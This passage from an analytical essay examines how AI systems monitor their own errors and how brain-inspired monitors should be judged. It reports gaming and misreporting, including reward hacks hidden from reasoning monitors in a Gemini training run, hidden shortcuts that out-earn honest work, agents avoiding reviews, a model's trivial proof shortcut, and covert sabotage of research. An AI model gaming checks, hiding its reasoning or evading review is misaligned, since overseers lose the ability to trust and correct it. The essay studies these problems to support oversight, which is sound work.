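The controller earns a bonus for brevity only when the final answer is correct. Wrong answers all receive the same penalty, so the controller gains nothing by stopping early and failing. If three correct attempts at a problem take 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, the shortest earns the full bonus, the middle one earns half and the longest earns none. Attempts of 200, 300 and 400 tokens would earn the same three bonuses, although the savings are a tenth as large. The reward therefore favours shorter solutions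 without measuring what the tokens are worth.

With the 7-billion-parameter model used in training, MetaCtrl raised average accuracy by 4.7 points and cut response length by 53.3 per cent. With Qwen3 14B, which was not used in training, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points and cut length by 50.3 per cent. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it cut length by 45.6 per cent, but accuracy barely changed, from 62.3 to 62.1 per cent. When a general-purpose model with 552 billion parameters served as the controller, accuracy was 7.6 points lower than with MetaCtrl. Judging when to stop thus seems to depend on specific training as well as general ability. The length figures count only the reasoning model's text, so the total saving is smaller once the controller's computation is included.

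*CoT²-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also counts the computation used for control. The system develops several lines of reasoning at once and scores each by its apparent quality and how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. It can extend, drop or repair a line, give an answer, or abstain. Every model call counts towards the budget, including those that evaluate and repair the reasoning. Given the same maximum budget, the system scored 2.9 points higher than the best alternative on average across 15 benchmarks.

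CoT²-Meta chooses which line of reasoning to extend using a formula similar to those for slot-machine problems, where a gambler has to find the best machine while playing. Hay and colleagues argue that such formulas don't suit decisions about computation. A gambler loses money by trying a bad machine, but examining a bad line of reasoning takes no more computation than examining a good one. The formulas therefore avoid unpromising options too much, and they include no rule for when to stop. CoT²-Meta adds confidence thresholds for stopping and abstaining. These thresholds make it practical, but they don't compare the expected gain from another step with the computation it would take.

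### Detecting a problem without acting on it

A controller can fail because it doesn't detect a problem or because it detects one and does nothing. *MIRROR* (2026) concludes that the second failure is the main one. The 16 models it tested were overconfident. They could partly predict which subjects they would do well in, but they made little use of this when deciding how to act. The researchers then moved more and more of the decision outside the model. In a follow-up with five models, this reduced failures by an average of 70 per cent. But any rule that blocks risky attempts will reduce failures, so a rule's value also depends on how many successes it blocks.

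*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) found a similar gap in models that answer from retrieved documents. The models often acknowledged contradictions between the documents. But in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rates of dangerous answers with and without this acknowledgment differed by no more than 10 percentage points. The gap was wider in larger models, and changing the prompt did not close it. The models' activations contained information about the danger, so the failure seems to occur when the model chooses what to do.

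In other experiments, the failure came earlier, in monitoring rather than control. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), models with 7 to 15 billion parameters stated their confidence as they reasoned, but it did not reflect their errors. When the researchers inserted an expression of uncertainty at the point of an error, the models were able to correct the error.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) suggests that the missing signal might be in the models' activations. It used 1,400 worked solutions to maths problems, with five kinds of error. Probes of the activations detected the errors, even when the researchers tested a probe on a kind of error left out of its training. The models' stated confidence was useless by comparison, because they effectively used only two levels and were wrong equally often at both. A designer who relied on stated confidence would therefore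 conclude that the models had no such signal.

The remedy depends on which step fails. If the model can repair errors but doesn't report them, a probe or a separate monitor could supply the warning. If it reports errors but doesn't act on them, software outside the model has to decide what to do. *SOMA* (2026) does both by using a fast model to monitor a slower one's reasoning. It reduced unnecessary reasoning by 36 per cent in one model and 16 per cent in another without lowering average accuracy. It also raised the models' rates of declining to answer unanswerable questions by 17 and 21 percentage points.

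A system can be right not to act on a warning. In the third row of the earlier table, for example, a system that estimates a 20 per cent chance of error is right to answer without checking. To show that a model has ignored its own monitoring, researchers have to establish that a better action was available and worth the effort.

### Whose costs?

All these calculations depend on a measure of how bad an error is. If that measure comes from the system's own objective, any fault in the objective also affects its monitoring. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for passing tests. A security flaw that no test covers doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If there is a 2 per cent chance of such a flaw, and a search uses resources worth 1 and finds 60 per cent of flaws, the agent calculates that searching would lose 1. But if the flaw would lose the developers 100, the search would prevent an expected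 loss of 1.2, so they would want the agent to do it. Better calculation doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that calculated perfectly would still skip the search.

The problem is worse when a check might lead people to stop the agent. If finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and a review has a 30 per cent chance of ending the task, the review reduces the agent's expected value by 3 and also takes time. The agent would have the strongest reason to avoid a review when its plans were most likely to alarm a reviewer. The conflict formula at least detects problems without using any values, although a system still needs values to decide how to respond.

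Mistaken estimates can also make a system skip valuable checks, even if its objective is right. In tests by Kaddour's group, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success on 73 per cent of programming tasks but succeeded on 35 per cent. Suppose a check costs $1 and repairs 30 per cent of errors that cost $10 each. At the predicted error rate, the check would save $0.81 on average, so it would not be worth doing. At the actual rate, it would save $1.95. Rare errors can also mislead a system that learns the value of checking from its own results. If one action in 1,000 goes badly wrong, there is an 82 per cent chance that 200 checks in a row will find nothing. The system may then learn to treat checks as useless, even if preventing a single disaster would justify them all.

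One reply is to require a minimum number of checks, whatever the system calculates. For instance, an agent might always need a person's approval before sending a payment or deleting a database. This wastes effort when the action is safe, but if only one action in 100 requires a check, the average waste is at most one hundredth of a check's effort per action. The TRIAGE results also suggest that a crude fixed rule can be better than a model's own judgement, since equal limits did better than the limits the models chose.

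A required check helps only if the system does it properly. An agent that places no value on finding security flaws could run the search and barely read the results. Developers can reduce this risk by having separate software or people do the check. They can also inspect a random sample of the actions the system chose not to check. Without this sample, they would have no record of errors in those actions and could not tell whether the system was right to skip the checks.

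Another reply is to let people set the costs separately from the system that does the task. The mathematics allows this, because Hay's group treat the payoffs and the cost of computation as given, and a designer can add a fixed budget. Kleinman and colleagues describe the same trade-off as the reward for the task minus a penalty for each token, with the user choosing the size of the penalty. But their effort setting applies to a whole question, so a user can't use it to say that one kind of error is a hundred times worse than another. In SOMA, the designer describes the objective in ordinary language and lists the actions the monitor may take, which leaves more room for such distinctions but relies on the monitor to interpret them.

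People can set the wrong costs too. Suppose cautious overseers raise the cost of an error from 10 to 1,000 and leave the other numbers in the second row of the table unchanged. The system would then ask for help whenever the chance of an error was above 0.5 per cent. Its users would get so many requests that they might start approving them unread, and the real cost of asking for help would no longer be 3.

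## Where do arguments from the brain mislead designers?

An engineer who builds a monitor modelled on the ACC might expect it to work because the ACC works. The engineer is then assuming that neuroscientists know what the region computes, that the same computation would help a machine, that the module performs that computation, that training won't corrupt the signal, and that the signal detects the failures people care about. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true.

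### From activity to function

Researchers make a reverse inference when they conclude from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process took place. *When fixing problems kills personal development* gives the ACC as a classic example of how this goes wrong. Early studies showed that the region responds to conflict, and many later papers treated activity there as a sign that a task involved conflict. But physical or mental effort can activate the region without conflict, so activity alone can't show which process occurred.

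Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), argued that reverse inferences are not logically valid but can still carry some information. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* uses Bayes' theorem to show how much:

P(COG | ACT) = P(ACT | COG) × P(COG) / P(ACT)

COG means that the mental process occurred, and ACT means that the region was active. The table uses invented numbers.

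| Chance of conflict before the scan | Region active if there is conflict | Region active if there is none | Chance of conflict given activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| 30% | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 94% |

Activity is strong evidence of conflict only in the second row, where the region is rarely active without it. In the last row, the task already makes conflict likely, as the Stroop task does, so the scan adds little evidence. Botvinick and colleagues noted in 2001 that researchers had found ACC activity in many kinds of tasks, including language, memory, imagery and movement, and proposed conflict as the common factor. But if many of those tasks didn't involve conflict, the ACC is closer to the first row than the second.

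A developer could make the same mistake by calling a hidden feature an error detector because it is more active on a language model's wrong answers.

Even complete data may not reveal what a component does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip fully, so they could check every conclusion. They could record all 3,510 transistors and disable any one. They counted starting up each of three video games as a "behaviour" of the chip.

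The researchers disabled transistors one at a time, as in a very precise lesion study. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when disabled. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and none specialises in a game, but a neuroscientist might have concluded from these results that some were specific to Donkey Kong. Recordings were also misleading, because the activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the researchers knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it.

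Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor and warn against generalising too readily from one to the other. Their methods had some success, since one analysis picked out signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Psychologists try something similar with tasks like the Stroop, although no task isolates one process completely. AI developers can test their methods in advance. They could build a conflict unit into a small network, as Botvinick and colleagues did, and see whether coworkers who don't know about it can find it.

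Brain data are more persuasive when theories make different predictions about them. Henson (2006) called this forward inference. Suppose two tasks use the same mental processes according to one theory, but not according to another. If they produce different patterns of brain activity, the second theory gains support. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* points out that this assumes a single process doesn't use different brain regions in the two tasks, and that both theories may still be wrong. The 1999 study of conflict adaptation was persuasive in a similar way, because it tested two theories that predicted opposite changes in the ACC. Such experiments deserve more weight from designers than reports that the ACC was active during a difficult task.

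### From a brain mechanism to a good design

Suppose neuroscientists did establish that the ACC computes conflict. This would not make the ACC the source of the design idea, because psychologists and computer scientists had already proposed that conflict should trigger control. Botvinick and colleagues credit several of them:

- Berlyne suggested in 1960 that conflict makes people shift their attention in ways that reduce the conflict.
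- In Norman and Shallice's theory of 1986, routine actions compete with one another, and a supervisory system intervenes when this competition doesn't produce a suitable action. The theory doesn't specify what triggers the supervisor, but Botvinick and colleagues think it implies unresolved conflict.
- Soar, a program that Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom described in 1987, starts a problem-solving procedure when it reaches an impasse. One kind of impasse occurs when it has selected two incompatible rules at once.
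- Schneider and Detweiler proposed a system in 1987 in which a central controller steps in when conflicting messages arrive at the same module.

According to Botvinick and colleagues, most of this work used conflict because it made sense or solved a computational problem, not because experiments had found it in the brain. The problem is crosstalk, in which simultaneous processes that share a pathway disrupt each other. Shaffer showed in 1975 that people do much worse at typing from dictation and reading aloud when they try to do both at once. The words they hear and the words they see both activate responses in speech and in typing. If one purpose of control is to prevent such interference, interference is a natural sign that control is too weak. This argument applies to any system, biological or artificial, with parallel processes and shared parts.

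The merit of the design therefore doesn't depend on whether the ACC computes conflict. Either way, disagreement among a language model's answers would predict its errors as well as it does now, and would still miss the errors that the model makes every time.

Brain data can still help a designer. Conflict might regulate a toy network well but fail in a large system that handles many kinds of task. If a brain relied on conflict, that would show the mechanism can work at that scale. Such evidence also helps a designer choose which of many possible signals to test first. The evidence from the ACC is only modest, because some patients with damage to the region still adjust normally after conflict.

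Copying the brain may also lead designers to overlook better options. Unlike a person, a language model can answer the same question ten times from an identical state, and agreement among those answers was the best single predictor of errors in Althoubi's tests.

### From a name to a mechanism

A module with a name from neuroscience may not do what the name suggests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, audited an open-source agent system that connects a language model to 25 modules with names such as "global workspace", "theory of mind" and "dopamine system". For each module, they asked:

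1. What does it compute?
2. Is it a real algorithm, a table of fixed rules, a placeholder or something else?
3. Does the computed value reach any output?
4. Does the module have side effects?

A value counted as reaching an output only if it could affect the system's actions or the content it returned. Four language-model agents read the code and gave line numbers as evidence for their verdicts.

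None of the 25 modules influenced what the system did next. In 18 of them, the computed value never reached an output. Four others affected only decorative text or data that nothing used. Two did some real work, but the software discarded the results or simply reported success. The last one called the language model but didn't use seven results it had computed beforehand.

Several of the faulty modules were supposed to monitor the system itself. The self-awareness module measured hallucination by counting keywords, chose its uncertainty at random, and calculated a score for confirmation bias but always returned zero. The "intuition engine's" confidence rose to the maximum because the software reported every attempt as a success. The global workspace gave the same "consciousness score", 0.3867, for 200 different sets of content. Checking that the code runs would not reveal these faults.

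Chen and colleagues then ran experiments on 11 of the modules and on one module from a second system. They had set 61 criteria in advance. The results met 53 and failed 5, and the other 3 were partly met or ambiguous. No experiment on the 11 modules contradicted the verdict from reading the code.

Two repairs showed that a disconnected module can contain a sound mechanism. The planner solved 1 of 36 test tasks at first, 23 after the researchers fixed four faults, and all 36 after they fixed a fifth. Another module computed an adjustment to the system's processing and then discarded it. Applying the adjustment reduced errors by 52 per cent, although the researchers had chosen a task that suited the mechanism and reported only one run. The dopamine module was meant to learn from prediction errors, but a faulty formula made its value estimates grow without limit. Correcting the formula stopped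 this, but the module still performed worse than a textbook algorithm.

An audit of one system can't show how common these failures are. The second system had 41 modules, and Chen and colleagues tested only one in depth. That module's mathematics was real, but a wiring fault had disconnected its check for false positives. For 14 of the 25 modules in the main system, the researchers relied only on the auditing agents' judgements of the code, and they did not measure how consistent those judgements were. Still, any developer can use the same basic test on a monitor by forcing its reading up and then down to see whether the agent behaves differently.

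*PsychoAgent* is more careful, stating that its "ACC-inspired" controller does not simulate the brain. Its experiment tested another part of the system, a rule that ranks relevant memories by emotional importance. The designers had marked ten memories in each of three scenarios as critical to a conflict. The full system retrieved 93 per cent of these, while a version without the ranking rule retrieved 50 per cent. Both versions put 20 memories in the prompt, so the full system did not do better just by retrieving more.

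However, five people who rated the responses without knowing which version had produced them found no significant difference in quality. The experiment also did not test the supposedly ACC-like controller, because the two versions differed only in how they ranked memories.

Names from neuroscience can be useful if designers treat them as testable claims. In psychological theory, a global workspace selects one of several competing contents and broadcasts it to other processes, so a developer can test whether a module with that name does both. A module called a conflict monitor should give a higher reading when two incompatible options are both strong than when only one is, and its reading should affect what the system does next.

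### From an evolved signal to a training target

Training can quieten a model's alarm, as practice quietens the ACC, but it may leave the behaviour that the alarm was meant to detect.

This happened at Google by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During this small run, which was not part of any production model, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

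Anyone who monitored the run by counting those words would have thought that hacking was becoming rarer. If hacks rose by the same 26 per cent as the signs of them, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. At the end, 64 per cent of hacks were still mentioned in the reasoning, so it had become a less reliable signal but not a useless one. Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

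A conflict signal is safer to use in Botvinick's simulations than in training a language model. In the simulations, conflict can change only a few settings, such as attention to the middle letter, and not the connections that determine how much conflict is measured. Training a language model can change all of its connections, including those that produce the signal. Training can therefore lower the signal by solving the problem or by hiding it, and it will reinforce whichever earns more reward.

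One can still argue for training against a monitor. In a hypothetical example, a model earns 1 point for passing a test and receives a penalty if the monitor detects it taking a shortcut.

| Strategy | Chance of passing | Chance of getting caught | Average reward if penalty is 1 | Average reward if penalty is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Open shortcut | 90% | 90% | 0.0 | −1.8 |
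| Hidden shortcut | 90% | 20% | **0.7** | 0.3 |

Moving from the smaller penalty to the larger one changes the best strategy from hidden shortcuts to honest work. Training against a monitor can therefore succeed if the monitor catches enough hidden shortcuts. But if the model learns to hide them so well that the monitor catches only 5 per cent, a hidden shortcut earns 0.75 even with the larger penalty. The developer needs another way to discover that this has happened, such as having people inspect a sample of solutions or keeping a second monitor out of training.

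Natural selection may have kept the brain's error signals accurate, since animals whose signals no longer tracked their mistakes would presumably have been less likely to survive. A training run has no comparable check on a model's error signals unless the developer adds one.

### From smooth processing to good aims

In Stroop and flanker experiments, the experimenter sets the goal and knows the right answer. These experiments can show how people monitor their performance, but not how they might notice that they are pursuing the wrong goal. An AI monitor based on this research likewise can't detect that the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

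Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its backlog of customer complaints, and the agent closes them all without replying. If the agent considers no alternative, conflict is zero. If it predicts a smaller backlog with a probability of 0.95 and gets one, the PRO model's negative surprise is 0.05. The plan's expected value is high because the agent values a smaller backlog and closing complaints takes little effort. An agent that tried to resolve the complaints would meet difficult cases and its signals would look worse, so a manager who relied on these signals would choose the wrong agent.

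*Reward Hacking*, a digest that covers Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which researchers asked the model to prove an inequality that can't be proved. They tracked a pattern in its activations that they had labelled "desperate". The pattern grew steadily stronger as the model repeatedly failed, then weakened sharply when it adopted a trivial shortcut, setting the free variables to zero. The signal was therefore strongest while the model was still attempting the proof and fell when it did something worse.

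This signal could still have been a useful warning, because it rose early enough for a developer to review the run before the model took the shortcut. Conflict might also reveal a problem with a model's goals while two goals are competing, for instance when a user's instruction opposes a habit from training. But once one goal dominates, there may be no conflict left to detect.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2026) similarly distinguishes a model that fails to notice a harm from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway. The two need different safeguards. The blog's examples include models that covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to an experiment. Better error detection might help a model that had overlooked a harm, but it would not stop one that intended the sabotage, and could even make that model better at it.

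To distinguish these cases, Anthropic examines what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had and, with caution, what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic also checks how the behaviour changes in similar runs. This kind of monitoring requires a standard from outside the model, such as a user's instructions or a list of forbidden actions, because comparing the model's behaviour with its own goal can't reveal that the goal is wrong.

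### A fair test of brain-inspired design

Neuroscience has given designers some useful ideas. Research on people separated detecting a problem from choosing and carrying out a response, and this distinction makes it easier to find where an AI system fails. Sun and colleagues drew on this research for DS-MCM's two-stage monitor. The field's disputes are also useful. For example, a developer who knows about the argument over time on task is more likely to check whether an apparent signal of uncertainty only reflects the length of an answer.

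To find out whether a brain-inspired monitor is worth using, a developer has to compare it with an ordinary method that uses the same amount of computation. Most monitors use extra computation, which often improves results however a system uses it. The table shows invented results for an agent with and without reviews of its work.

| System | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 100 | 60% |
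| Reviews when conflict is high | 120 | 66% |
| Same number of reviews at random steps | 120 | 63% |
| Same number of reviews at the longest steps | 120 | 66% |

Reviewing at random times provides half of the 6-percentage-point gain that seems to come from the conflict monitor. The other half comes from choosing when to review, and step length guides that choice as well as conflict does. The results would justify a well-timed review, but not a monitor that measures conflict.

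A comparison between a brain-inspired monitor and an ordinary method should count the computation the monitor uses and any data used to tune it. The developer should also tune the ordinary method just as carefully, and test both on kinds of task not used in tuning. Otherwise the brain-inspired method might do better only because its designers spent more time on it.

Such a test also needs enough tasks. Suppose two systems attempt the same tasks, and exactly one of them succeeds on 15 per cent of those tasks. A developer would need about 470 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 5 percentage points in their success rates, by the usual standard of statistical significance. Many of the comparisons that designers cite are much smaller. The test of DS-MCM's components used 100 questions, and PsychoAgent's used three scenarios.
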